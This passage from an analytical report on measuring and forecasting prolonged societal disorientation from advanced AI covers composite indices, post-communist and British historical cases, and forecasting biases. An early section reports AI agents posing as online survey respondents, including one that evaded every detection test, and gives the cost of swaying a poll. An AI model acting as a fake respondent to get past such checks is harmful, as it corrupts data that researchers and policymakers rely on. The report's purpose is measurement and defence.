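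This shows what an agent can do once it is inside a survey, not that agents are getting in. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected that Westwood had conflated people who use a chatbot to help with their answers, agents to whom a person gives a link, and agents that live undetected inside a survey company's panel. Agents of the last kind would need a credible account history and would have to get past checks on devices and behaviour. The distinction is a good one, although the journal rejected the reply and two of its five authors have or had ties to Prolific, a survey platform.

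Better evidence came in October 2026 from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first gave detection tests to 211 people in person, of whom 2.4 per cent failed. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent on CloudResearch's service that draws on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The platform samples were small, between 76 and 205 respondents, so the individual rates are rough. The suspect answers also changed a result, because respondents who failed the tests rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than the others did.

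The tests can't detect people who only get help from a chatbot, and that may be much more common. In a pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45 per cent of participants recruited through Prolific copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question. Ordinary fraud also continues. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people who make money by filling in surveys meant for residents of other countries. Researchers had mistaken their answers for those of bots.

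Zhang and colleagues are not very worried about the most sophisticated agents. An agent whose designer had full knowledge of their tests was never caught, but it cost $6.23 per survey, and each survey paid $1. That loss would deter someone who wanted the payment, but not someone who wanted to move a poll, because 52 answers would cost only about $324. The attacker would still have to get fake accounts into the sample.

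Trust surveys are vulnerable to AI agents posing as respondents because the changes they measure are small. Suppose that 5 per cent of respondents are agents, and that 80 per cent of the agents and 40 per cent of the real people say they trust the government. The survey would report 42 per cent. That two-point error is nearly as large as the fall in trust that the OECD recorded between 2021 and 2023. The OECD and the Reuters Institute both collect most or all of their answers online. There is no evidence here that agents have affected either survey, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test Ipsos, the firm that ran most of the OECD's fieldwork. But from now on, a panel can't assume that a two-point movement in an online survey reflects a real change in people's answers.

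Text-based indices face a slower version of the problem. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that a detection program classed about 9 per cent of 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 as partly or wholly AI-generated. If a language model writes "uncertainty" more often than the reporters it replaces, an index that counts the word will rise even if uncertainty itself has not changed. The same would be true of the World Uncertainty Index if the analysts behind it began drafting with AI. The size of any such effect is unknown. A panel could look for it by having people read a random sample of articles each year and comparing their judgements with the word count.

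*From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an agent that can answer questions about shampoo fluently and at length but has never used it. The remedy is to collect more data from sources that agents can't easily enter. Westwood thinks surveys that draw people from lists of addresses are probably immune, and *Public opinion trends in American society* makes a similar case for face-to-face interviews. These surveys cost more and happen less often. Court records, statute books and tax receipts don't depend on respondents, which is another reason to build the count of reversed rules.

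### Combining the measures

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, published in 2008 by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains how to combine measures in different units into one indicator. Four of its steps are most relevant here.

The first is to standardize, so that index points and percentages become comparable. The panel takes a measure's value this year, subtracts its average over a fixed baseline period, and divides by its standard deviation, which is roughly how far it typically strayed from that average:

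score = (this year's value − baseline average) / baseline standard deviation

Scores for measures such as trust, where a fall is bad, need their sign reversed. For the World Uncertainty Index with all countries weighted equally, the yearly values from 2005 to 2024 have an average of 20,042 and a standard deviation of 4,856. The average for 2025 was 46,418, so the score for that year is (46,418 − 20,042) / 4,856, or 5.4.

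The choice of baseline can affect the scores more than later events do. Measured against 1990 to 2009, when the index was lower and steadier, 2025 scores 19.5 and every year since 2010 scores above 1, including a quiet year like 2024. The panel therefore has to fix the baseline before it looks at the results, and should also publish the scores for at least one alternative baseline.

The measures within a domain are imperfect readings of the same thing, so it makes sense to take a weighted average, which lets their errors partly cancel. The measures closest to the definition of disorientation should get the most weight. In institutions, for example, reversed rules might get half the weight, with predictable enforcement and trust sharing the rest. Statistical methods can set weights based on how the measures move together, but two trust surveys aren't more important than a count of repealed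 laws just because they rise and fall together.

The panel could go most wrong in the third step, aggregation. If it averaged the scores across domains, calm in one could cancel trouble in another. Suppose an invented Country F scores 1.4 for institutions, 1.1 for shared knowledge and 0.2 for the economy, while an invented Country G scores 0.2, 0.1 and 3.0. If the threshold is an average of 1, G meets it with 1.1 and F falls short with 0.9. If at least two domains have to score 1 or more, F meets the threshold and G does not.

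The two-of-three rule fits the definition, which assumes that people can often cope with the failure of one domain if the other two are steady. G still has two steady domains, and would even if its economy's score rose from 3.0 to 6.0. F has only one, although none of its domains is as bad as G's economy. With three domains, the rule is the same as applying the threshold to the median score, which doesn't depend on how extreme the worst score is. The median is 1.1 for F and 0.2 for G.

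Real data can produce a result like country G's. If the World Uncertainty Index were the only measure for the economy, its 2025 value of 5.4 would give a three-domain average of 1.8 even if institutions and shared knowledge were exactly normal. A panel that used averages would have declared the world disoriented because analysts were using one word more often.

The last step is to test how far the verdict depends on choices that could reasonably have been different.

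| Rule | Country F | Country G |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 1, equal weights | 0.90, no | 1.10, yes |
| Average of at least 1, economy given a fifth of the weight | 1.04, yes | 0.72, no |
| Two domains at 0.8 or more | Yes | No |
| Two domains at 1 or more | Yes | No |
| Two domains at 1.2 or more | No | No |

If the panel averages the domain scores, cutting the economy's weight from a third to a fifth reverses both verdicts. The two-of-three rule needs no weights between domains, but it depends on the threshold, and F no longer meets the rule if the threshold rises to 1.2. If measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard error of 0.2 for each score, the chance that F really has two domains above 1 is about two in three. The panel should therefore record F as probably beyond its thresholds.

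A score of 1 isn't enough on its own to show that a society is disoriented. If a country's scores followed a bell curve around its normal level, each domain would pass 1 in about 16 per cent of ordinary years. Two or more domains would pass it in the same year about 7 per cent of the time if they moved independently, and more often if they moved together. A small change can also give a very steady country a high score, because its baseline deviation is tiny. The panel should therefore use the scores to choose which years to examine, and the test in words to decide whether most people in those years could plan.

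A panel can apply some of these measures much further back than others. The OECD trust survey began in 2021, the World Uncertainty Index series starts in 1990, and V-Dem's data go back to 1789. Hartley has built a newspaper index of policy uncertainty for 1800 to 1964. For any case before the late twentieth century, the panel would have to rely mainly on expert ratings, old newspapers and the work of historians.

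## How often it has happened before and how long it lasted

To estimate a base rate, a forecaster has to count both how often something happened and how often it could have happened. The second count is harder. Historians can list countries that went through years of instability, but countries that met a similar shock and stayed steady are easy to overlook.

### Choosing the cases

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a panel applies the two-of-three rule to 40 rich countries over 75 years and finds three cases of prolonged disorientation. That is three in 3,000 country-years, or 0.1 per cent a year, which gives one country a chance of about 1 per cent over ten years. The panel then looks at 28 countries whose whole economic system had broken down and finds ten cases, or 36 per cent. Both figures are correct for the group they describe, but past cases can't settle which group a country facing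 advanced AI belongs to.

The base rate depends as much on how a bad outcome is defined as on which countries are included. Of 26 countries in Eastern Europe, the former Soviet Union and Mongolia with comparable figures, only Poland had passed its 1989 output by 1996. A panel that counted lost output as a bad outcome would get a base rate of 96 per cent. But *The Post-communist Transition at 30* (Djankov and Jolevski, 2020) describes the first years after communism in Czechoslovakia as orderly, and many people there could probably plan ahead, even though Czech and Slovak output was still about a tenth below its old level in 1996. Adding China and Vietnam, which also moved towards markets but kept growing, would lower the output-based rate to 89 per cent.

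The safest way to choose cases is by how they began, before looking at how they ended. The panel should write down what kind of shock qualifies, include every country that had one, and then apply the definition of prolonged disorientation.

### Russia after 1991

Russia is the clearest modern case. The government freed most prices in January 1992, and inflation averaged more than 1,500 per cent that year. Inflation was still nearly 200 per cent in 1995, fell to 17 per cent in 1997, and rose again after the government defaulted on its debt in August 1998. Few households could sensibly take out a loan or save for a child's training, so the economy was probably beyond its threshold in most years from 1992 to 1999.

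Output took longer to recover. In 1996 it was 57 per cent of its 1989 level. *Shock vs gradualism reconsidered*, a comparison of reform paths, reports that by 2005 only Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan among the former Soviet republics had passed their 1989 output. The official figures may exaggerate the fall. The Soviet economy was already shrinking in 1991, under communism, as a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2000) pointed out. Starting the count in 1991 is a fair correction, but it removes a decline of only about 5 per cent of 1989 output, on average across the republics, from the 43 per cent fall by 1996.

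Institutions changed just as abruptly. The Soviet state ceased to exist in December 1991. In October 1993 President Boris Yeltsin sent tanks against the parliament, and two months later a new constitution replaced Russia's weak presidency with a strong one. Djankov and Jolevski write that rapid privatization lacked transparency and helped create an oligarchy. From March 1998 to August 1999 the country had four new prime ministers. A count of reversed rules would be better evidence than a list of upheavals, but a firm probably could not have planned three years ahead in these conditions.

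The evidence on shared knowledge is much weaker. Global Brief's *Where Russia now stands* (2009) reports that spending on research and development fell from 3.5 per cent of GDP in the late Soviet Union to 1.3 per cent in Russia. This measures spending on new knowledge, not whether courts and rival parties can agree on a fact. There is also some evidence that official knowledge survived. Timonin, Danilova and colleagues (2017), in *Recent Mortality Trend Reversal in Russia*, found no sign that Russia systematically failed to register deaths, though its figures for the very old are doubtful. A panel would have to record this domain as unknown, but Russia still qualifies on the other two.

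Male life expectancy in Russia fell from 64.4 years in 1965 to 61.7 in 1984. It recovered during an anti-alcohol campaign in the late 1980s, then fell to 57.4 in 1994, the lowest figure on record. It rose by 3.8 years by 1998, fell back to 58.9 by 2003, and reached 65.5 in 2014. *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region* reports that the rate of early death among Russian men rose by 68 per cent between 1990 and 1994.

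Disorientation can't explain all of this, because the decline began in the 1960s and alcohol became easier to get when the campaign ended, just before the economy collapsed. *The burden of disease in Russia from 1980 to 2016* links the crisis partly to stress, which harms the heart directly and leads people to drink more. As evidence, it cites the Baltic states, where life expectancy recovered quickly in the late 1990s while Russia was going through another economic crisis.

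The length of the Russian case depends on what has to recover.

| What has to recover | Trouble begins | Recovery | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to plan, judged by prices and institutions | 1992 | About 2000 | About 8 years |
| Output, compared with 1989 | 1990 | After 2005 | More than 15 years |
| Male life expectancy, compared with 1965 | Around 1990 | Between 2004 and 2014 | About 14 to 24 years |

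Only the first row matches the definition, and its dates are a matter of judgement. One calmer year, 1997, does not count as the end of the episode. FEPS's *Social impacts of transition* describes two conflicting accounts of the post-communist 1990s, one of a sharp recession followed by recovery and the other of a social disaster. This table could support either account.

### Why Poland recovered sooner

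Poland also had a failing planned economy, freed most of its prices at once in January 1990, and had inflation of several hundred per cent that year. But its output fell for only two years before growing again in 1992. According to Djankov and Jolevski, income per person rose by 234 per cent in Poland and 53 per cent in Russia over roughly three decades.

Poland had five prime ministers between August 1989 and October 1993, so a panel that counted prime ministers would have judged its institutions as unstable as Russia's. Unlike Russia's governments, Poland's kept to roughly the same course, towards a market economy and membership of the European Union. Poland's disorientation probably lasted about three years, which is too short to count as prolonged.

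Economists disagree about the reason. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that countries which reformed early and fast had shorter recessions. Poland fits this argument well, but the Baltic states are evidence against it. They liberalized more than any other former Soviet republics, yet according to *Shock vs gradualism reconsidered* they lost between 36 and 60 per cent of their output and had not regained their old peak by 2005. Uzbekistan delayed reform, lost 18 per cent, and was growing again in 1996. Over three decades, however, income per person grew more in all three Baltic states than in Uzbekistan, so the judgement on fast reform depends partly on the period measured.

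Another explanation is that the countries inherited different conditions. Soviet planners had built many factories that were not viable at market prices, and the state that should have managed their closure was breaking up. Poland, by contrast, kept its borders and ministries. But the Baltic states also had to build national institutions from scratch, and their economies still grew faster than Russia's in the long run.

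Djankov and Jolevski tested older causes across 29 countries and found that mainly Orthodox countries and those with less democratic accountability had grown less. These factors are hard to separate because the mainly Catholic and Protestant countries also tended to have weaker presidents, and many had once belonged to the Habsburg Empire. With only 29 countries, almost any trait that Poland shares with its neighbours and Russia lacks will seem to explain the difference in growth.

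Similar shocks led to about three years of disorientation in one of these two countries and eight in the other. Anyone who claims to know which case an AI shock would resemble is taking a side in an argument that economists haven't settled.

### Britain and "Engels' pause"

Britain's early industrialization resembles the AI case more closely in that new technology drove it. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compared growth in output per worker with growth in the real wage, meaning what a worker's pay could buy.

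| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

Robert Allen named the first period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, just as the pause was ending. Within it, from 1800 to 1830, the real wage didn't grow at all. An earlier version of the paper, *Capital accumulation, technological change, and the distribution of income*, dates the pause from 1800 to 1840. It therefore lasted 30, 40 or 60 years, depending on the start and end dates used.

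Allen's explanation is that the new inventions needed a lot of capital, such as mills and machines. Demand for capital pushed the profit rate from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 per cent by the middle of the nineteenth. Capital's share of national income doubled, while labour's fell from about 60 to about 50 per cent. Owners invested part of their profits, and once the stock of capital had caught up with what the technology required, wages rose along with output.

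Not everyone accepts the figures. The economic historian Gregory Clark calculated faster growth in wages and slower growth in output, which would mean that workers gained the most and there was no pause. Allen finds neither series convincing. Others accept the pause but blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain and kept food expensive. Allen replies that his model reproduces the pattern without them. In 2022 Nicholas Crafts, whose output estimates Allen had used, argued that labour's share of income had hardly changed. He found that wages fell behind output only when adjusted for the prices of what workers bought, rather than the prices of what they produced.

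Even if Allen is right, Britain probably doesn't meet the definition, because flat wages are easy to predict, even though they are hard on people. A labourer in 1825 who expected to live about as well as his father had would have been roughly right. Some groups, such as handloom weavers, had no such certainty. Weavers lost their trade to power looms over several decades, and a panel could reasonably record disorientation among them.

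British institutions held up better than wages did. *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the British state remained largely intact and functional through the unrest that began with the Peterloo massacre of 1819. Parliament widened the franchise in 1832 and rewrote the Poor Law in 1834, which were large changes, but people had time to adapt to them. France, by contrast, went through a series of revolutions between 1789 and 1870. As for shared knowledge, Engels drew much of his case against the factory owners from official British reports, so the two sides could at least argue from the same documents. Britain belongs among the comparable shocks, but as a long period of hardship in which at most one domain failed. It probably did not experience disorientation, and counting it as a case would add 30 to 60 years to the record.

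### A database of 168 crises

Daniel Hoyer, Peter Turchin and their colleagues built the Crisis Database (CrisisDB) because a handful of famous cases can support almost any theory. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) describes its 168 cases, which range from prehistoric to post-industrial societies.

According to FJehn's *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (2024), the team defined a crisis as a period of "high societal stress and risk of systemic dysfunction", in which unrest or institutional decline seemed to be rising compared with roughly the previous fifty years. The researchers found 250 cases by asking historians and searching the literature, then dropped 82 for lack of data. For each of the remaining 168, they recorded which outcomes had occurred from a fixed list that included civil war, an epidemic and the killing of a ruler.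 The severity score is the number of outcomes that occurred, up to 15.

Crises lasted a median of 22 years and ranged from under one year to more than 200. About half included a civil war, and only about 5 per cent ended in some kind of collapse. Severity roughly followed a bell curve. The outcomes were uncorrelated with one another, and Hoyer and colleagues conclude there is no typical crisis. More severe crises did not lead to more reform, but reforms followed 65 per cent of the crises that included a revolution and 23 per cent of the others.

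Hoyer, Francois and colleagues (2026), in *Flattening the curve on societal crisis*, write that the "vast majority" of cases ended in massive loss of life, failed institutions, civil war or complete collapse. This is compatible with a 5 per cent rate of collapse, because a case needs only one of the four outcomes to count, but a hurried reader could conclude that most societies in crisis collapse.

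The coding has several weaknesses:

- **The severity score adds unlike things.** An assassination and an epidemic count one point each. Since the outcomes are uncorrelated, two crises with the same score may have nothing in common.
- **Missing records can look like calm.** In an earlier version with 13 outcomes, Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating polycrisis*, grouped cases where nothing on the list happened with cases where the surviving sources mention nothing.
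- **The dates are debatable.** *Crises Averted* ends England's "Chartist" crisis in 1838, the year the People's Charter appeared. The movement named after that document had barely begun, and the same paper mentions country-wide strikes in 1842 and riots in 1848. Moving the end to 1848 lengthens the crisis from 19 years to 29.
- **The team has a theory to defend.** Several members helped develop an account in which crises come from falling living standards, rivalry within the elite and weak state finances. A second coding by people with no stake in it would be worth having.

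The database is also hard to use for studying disorientation, because the outcomes it covers are mostly violent and none shows whether people could plan. It has no matching sample of calm periods, so it can't be used to estimate the yearly chance that a crisis begins. Its coverage stops in the early twentieth century, although Seshat's *Exploring Polycrises* describes a second phase that will add modern societies.

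### Crises that left no record

Historians write about wars and revolutions far more than about tensions that eased. *Crises Averted* gives the example of the Medang Kingdom in eighth-century Indonesia, where ruling families of different religions competed without much violence. Many historians don't call this period a crisis.

Overlooking societies that settled their troubles quietly can badly distort a base rate. About 84 of the 168 recorded crises, or 50 per cent, included a civil war. If another 168 societies came under similar stress but settled their troubles quietly, the true rate would be 25 per cent. Nobody knows how many such societies there were. Missing records within a case bias the estimate the other way, since an unrecorded massacre makes a known crisis look milder, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

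None of the four avoided crises that *Crises Averted* examines was short. Rome's Conflict of the Orders, a struggle over debt, land and political office, lasted from 494 to 287 BCE. In those two centuries Rome more than tripled its population and came to dominate Italy, so it can hardly have been disoriented throughout. The database's periods evidently cover much more than disorientation, so its median of 22 years is more likely to be too long than too short as an estimate of how long disorientation lasts.

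### A rough range for duration

The lengths are about 3 years for Poland, 8 for Russia and 22 for the database. A fourth figure, about 13 years, is what the median would be if historians had missed one crisis for every one they recorded and all the missed ones were shorter than 22 years. The table uses each figure as the median length of a spell of disorientation and, like the earlier Markov example, assumes that the chance of recovery is the same every year.

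| Assumed median | Yearly chance of ending | Share lasting 5 years or more | Median length of those that do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (Poland) | 21% | 31% | 8 years |
| 8 years (Russia) | 8% | 65% | 13 years |
| 13 years (CrisisDB, adjusted) | 5% | 77% | 18 years |
| 22 years (CrisisDB) | 3% | 85% | 27 years |

Once a society has been disoriented for five years, a reasonable guess is that the typical spell will last between 8 and 27 years in total, and a forecaster who needed a single number could use 15. Individual spells would vary much more than this range. Even with Russia's figure as the median, a tenth of prolonged spells would last longer than 31 years.

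The range is a judgement and has no statistical confidence level. Two of its four rows each depend on a single country, and the other two depend on a database that covers more than prolonged disorientation. The range is still narrow enough to be useful, because a plan that assumes prolonged disorientation will end within six years is optimistic on every row.

### When the cause keeps changing

The enormous shocks in Russia and Poland came mostly at the start. Once prices were free and the old state had gone, people could begin to learn the new rules. A technology that keeps improving may change the rules again before people have learned them.

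A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a society needs three quiet years in a row to adjust, roughly what Poland took, and that each year there is a chance p of a new shock that sends it back to the beginning. With q = 1 − p, the expected time until it has adjusted is:

(1 − q³) / (p × q³)

Adjustment takes three years with no new shocks, 5.5 years if p is 0.25, and 14 years if p is 0.5. The time increases because the society is interrupted more often, not because it is worse at adjusting. These figures are probably too high for any given p, since real shocks would seldom undo all the progress people had made.

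Britain is evidence that a society can recover while change continues. Allen estimates that productivity growth from better technology and methods rose from 0.69 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830 to 0.94 per cent between 1830 and 1860. Wages still started to rise in the later period, because investment was catching up.

That comparison needs care for two reasons. Growth of under 1 per cent a year gave people a generation to adapt, and AI may not give them that long. The British recovery also depended on the new machines needing workers, so more capital raised demand for labour. If AI systems can do that work too, investment could catch up with the technology and wages might still not rise.

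## How to ask forecasters for its probability

Past cases give some idea of how long disorientation might last, but not of how likely advanced AI is to cause it. To estimate that probability, a planner has to ask forecasters, and their answers will depend partly on which other outcomes the question lists.

### What happens when a category is added

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein demonstrated this in 1978 with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their tree had seven branches for why a car might not start: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, mischief such as vandalism, and "all other problems". They asked people to divide 100 imaginary failures among the branches.

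People who saw the whole tree put about 8 failures under "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches, so those failures now belonged under "all other problems". Based on the first group's answers, the second group should have put about 47 failures there, but they put 14. A third group, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, should have put 61 there but put 23.

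Experienced mechanics did better, but they still added only about half as many failures to the last branch as they should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but did not adjust completely. These comparisons show that the answers were inconsistent, but they don't show which tree was more accurate.

A list that offers catastrophe, flourishing and "other" resembles the shortened tree. Forecasters will probably give "other" too little probability, and disorientation will get only part of that. But listing disorientation separately can lead them to give it too much. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, argued that people start by giving every listed event an equal chance and then adjust too little for what they know. This bias is called partition dependence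 because the answer depends on how the question divides the possibilities. In their five studies, knowledge of the subject weakened the bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

A question's wording can imply a list of outcomes without stating it. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a 2003 experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, discusses questions about whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. One wording makes people compare "hotter" with "not hotter", which suggests a chance of one half. Another makes them compare Sunday with the six other days, which suggests one seventh.

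With two outcomes, then, the pull is towards one half, and with three it is towards one third. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, used a model that makes the size of the effect easy to work out. It treats a stated probability as a mixture of the equal share and the person's real view:

stated probability = λ × (1/n) + (1 − λ) × real view

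Here n is the number of categories, and λ (lambda) is the weight on the equal share, 1/n. It is 0 for a forecaster whom the list doesn't influence and 1 for one who gives every category the same probability. As an invented example, suppose λ is 0.3 and a forecaster really believes that catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance and prolonged disorientation 6 per cent.

| Categories shown | Stated chance of catastrophe | Stated chance of prolonged disorientation |
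|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 22% | – |
| Catastrophe; prolonged disorientation; neither | 17% | 14% |
| Prolonged disorientation; no prolonged disorientation | – | 19% |

Adding the third category lowers the forecaster's stated chance of catastrophe by five percentage points, although she has learned nothing new. It also leads her to put the chance of disorientation at 14 per cent, more than twice her real estimate. A planner who saw only that figure might conclude that scenario writers had been neglecting a major danger.

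### Wider outcomes and longer deadlines

The choice of outcomes can also change how far apart two groups appear to be. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, ran an eight-week project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. Half were experts worried about AI, and half were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. FRI chose the groups because they disagreed, so their forecasts don't represent expert opinion in general.

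Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, report that the median concerned participant gave a final estimate of 20 per cent for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the median sceptic gave 0.12 per cent. The definition covered extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

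FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years. Besides extinction, the set included AI causing the population to fall by half and average human well-being to drop below 4 out of 10, measured by how people rate their own lives. The medians for this set were 40 and 30 per cent.

The two sides' forecasts converged when FRI asked about a wider list of outcomes than extinction. But FRI also extended the deadline, so we can't attribute the convergence to the wider list alone. Participants also gave a figure for the wider list by 2100, which helps to separate the effects of the two changes.

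| Question | Concerned median | Sceptic median | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 20 | 167 |
| Wider set by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27 | 4.6 |
| Wider set over 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |

Widening the set of outcomes accounted for most of the fall in the ratio between the two groups' forecasts, but it increased the gap in percentage points. That gap narrowed only when the deadline was extended to 3023, because the sceptics expected much of the trouble after 2100. Their medians were 12 per cent for 2100 to 2200 and 20 per cent for the rest of the period, against 3 and 1 per cent for the concerned group. Agreement over so long a period is not much use to a ministry planning for the 2030s.

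The item closest to disorientation is a large drop in well-being by 2100 because people misuse AI. The sceptics gave this a 4 per cent probability and the concerned group 2 per cent, which is unusual because the sceptics were more worried. But the threshold measures misery rather than people's ability to plan, and a rich, disoriented country might have a well-being score of 6. Rosenberg and colleagues also set no minimum duration, so one terrible year would count the same as thirty. The sceptics also mentioned a major collapse from which humanity recovers, but only as part of their reasoning and without saying how long recovery would take.

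### What current surveys ask

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its 2026 questions covered events both much smaller and much larger than a decade of societal disorientation. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarises the ninth wave, in which the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

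The same wave included a question about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. If AI progress by 2030 is rapid, the median expert gives this a 5 per cent chance by 2050 and 10 per cent by 2100. If progress is slow, the figures are 1 and 2 per cent. A country could spend ten years unable to make a budget without either kind of event happening. The five-year window in the second question applies only to the deaths, not to how long society stays unstable.

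In another question from that wave, the median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that, if progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. The question counts regimes on one date, so a country that had settled into an orderly dictatorship in 2031 would count the same as one whose ruler had changed the tax code every few months since then.

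Forecasts of economic and social conditions have a similar gap. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study from FRI and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. If AI progress is rapid, the experts expect the share of American adults who are working or looking for work to fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050. They attribute about half of the fall, roughly ten million jobs, to AI. Spread evenly, the whole fall would be about 0.3 percentage points a year, which schools and pension funds could plan around. The share could instead drop to 50 per cent, recover, and then drop again to 55 per cent. Karger and colleagues asked for values in 2030 and 2050, which can't distinguish these two paths.

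In LEAP's tenth wave, from June and July, forecasters predicted average life satisfaction worldwide. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the 2025 average was 5.44 out of 10 and that most median forecasts for 2040 were around 5.5 or 5.6, even with rapid AI progress. Forecasters pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the Covid pandemic had moved the average much. That is a good reason to predict little change, but it also suggests the measure could stay flat through years of disorientation.

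Other questions are about AI's overall effect. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that in the eighth wave 57.5 per cent of experts and 42 per cent of the public expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive. Someone who expected eight chaotic years followed by twelve very good ones could have answered "somewhat positive". Experts also estimated how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, giving a 35 per cent chance to the level of electricity and 24 per cent to that of agriculture, but an impact that large would not necessarily cause instability.

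The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) comes closest of these surveys to asking about instability directly. More than 1,300 experts described their outlook for the world as calm, stable, unsettled, turbulent or stormy. Half chose turbulent or stormy for the next two years, and 57 per cent did so for the next ten. Only 1 per cent chose calm for either period.

Those figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If every expert thought a turbulent decade was only slightly more likely than a calmer one, 100 per cent of them might choose "turbulent". The labels are also hard to interpret. In earlier editions, "turbulent" meant upheavals with an elevated risk of global catastrophe, and "stormy" meant that catastrophic risks were looming, so the scale mixed instability with the risk of catastrophe. Respondents choose one word for the whole ten years, so "stormy" could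 describe two stormy years or ten. The question is also not specifically about AI.

### The five AI worlds

In 2023, Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, whose later "hot mess" includes disorientation, described five worlds that AI might lead to. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls before AI changes society much. Futurama and AI-Dystopia have similar technology, which is powerful but still under human control. In Futurama it improves life for most people, as the industrial revolution eventually did, while in AI-Dystopia it brings mass surveillance, lost jobs and extreme inequality. The last two worlds have superintelligent AI, which looks after humanity in Singularia and destroys it in Paperclipalypse.

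Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the question *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* to its users in 2024. In October 2025, the 245 participating forecasters gave Futurama 29.9 per cent, AI-Dystopia 26.3 per cent and Singularia 18.3 per cent, which left about 25 per cent for the other two worlds. The forecast predates a year of very rapid progress in AI.

An equal split among five worlds would give each 20 per cent, and the three published figures are fairly close to that. They may reflect what forecasters believe, but partition dependence would produce the same pattern. Researchers could test this by splitting Futurama into two versions for half of the forecasters and checking whether its combined share rises.

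Metaculus plans to resolve the question on 1 January 2050, so its forecasters have to pick the world that best fits the long run. If a country became disoriented in 2030, recovered in 2042 and was thriving by 2049, the natural answer would be Futurama, and the result would not show the twelve years in which nobody could choose a career with any confidence.

### A model set of questions

A planner could ask forecasters the missing questions directly. The questions below apply the five-year, two-of-three rule from earlier in the report to the United Kingdom, but they would work for any country. A "disoriented year" is one in which the panel records at least two domains as clearly or probably beyond their thresholds. A year with too little evidence to judge doesn't count.

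| | Question | Resolution criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Will the United Kingdom have a disoriented year between 2027 and 2036? | Yes if the panel records at least one. Void if it records 2026 as disoriented, since the country would already have entered. |
| Duration | If so, how many disoriented years will the longest spell that begins in that period contain: 1 to 4, 5 to 9, or 10 or more? | The panel counts disoriented years until the spell ends or 2050 is over. A single better year pauses the count, and two in a row end the spell. |
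| Exit | If a spell reaches five disoriented years, what will have happened to it by the end of 2050: recovery, catastrophe, or neither? | Recovery means two years in a row with no more than one domain beyond its threshold. Catastrophe means the death of a tenth of humanity, and takes priority if it comes first. |
| AI's share | If a spell reaches five disoriented years, would the country have avoided this if AI had stayed as it was in 2022? | Yes if most panel members say so in a vote within a year of confirming the case. |

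If more than one spell reaches five years, the last two questions apply to the first of them.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance that a society becomes disoriented, and a 40 per cent chance that, if it does, the disorientation lasts five years or more. Her probability of prolonged disorientation is 0.30 × 0.40, or 12 per cent. Multiplying that by her answer on AI's share gives the part that depends on AI. A colleague might reach the same 12 per cent by expecting crises to be more frequent but seldom to last. The colleague should then favour preparing for the first year of a crisis, and the forecaster for the sixth.

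The question about AI's share depends on a judgement about a counterfactual world. Planners can check that judgement by asking for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, as Karger and colleagues did. If forecasters gave prolonged disorientation a 5 per cent chance under slow progress and 15 per cent under rapid progress, they would evidently think that faster AI progress makes it more likely, and no panel would have to decide whether AI was the cause. The comparison is imperfect because slow progress still involves some AI, and a world with rapid progress may differ in other ways.

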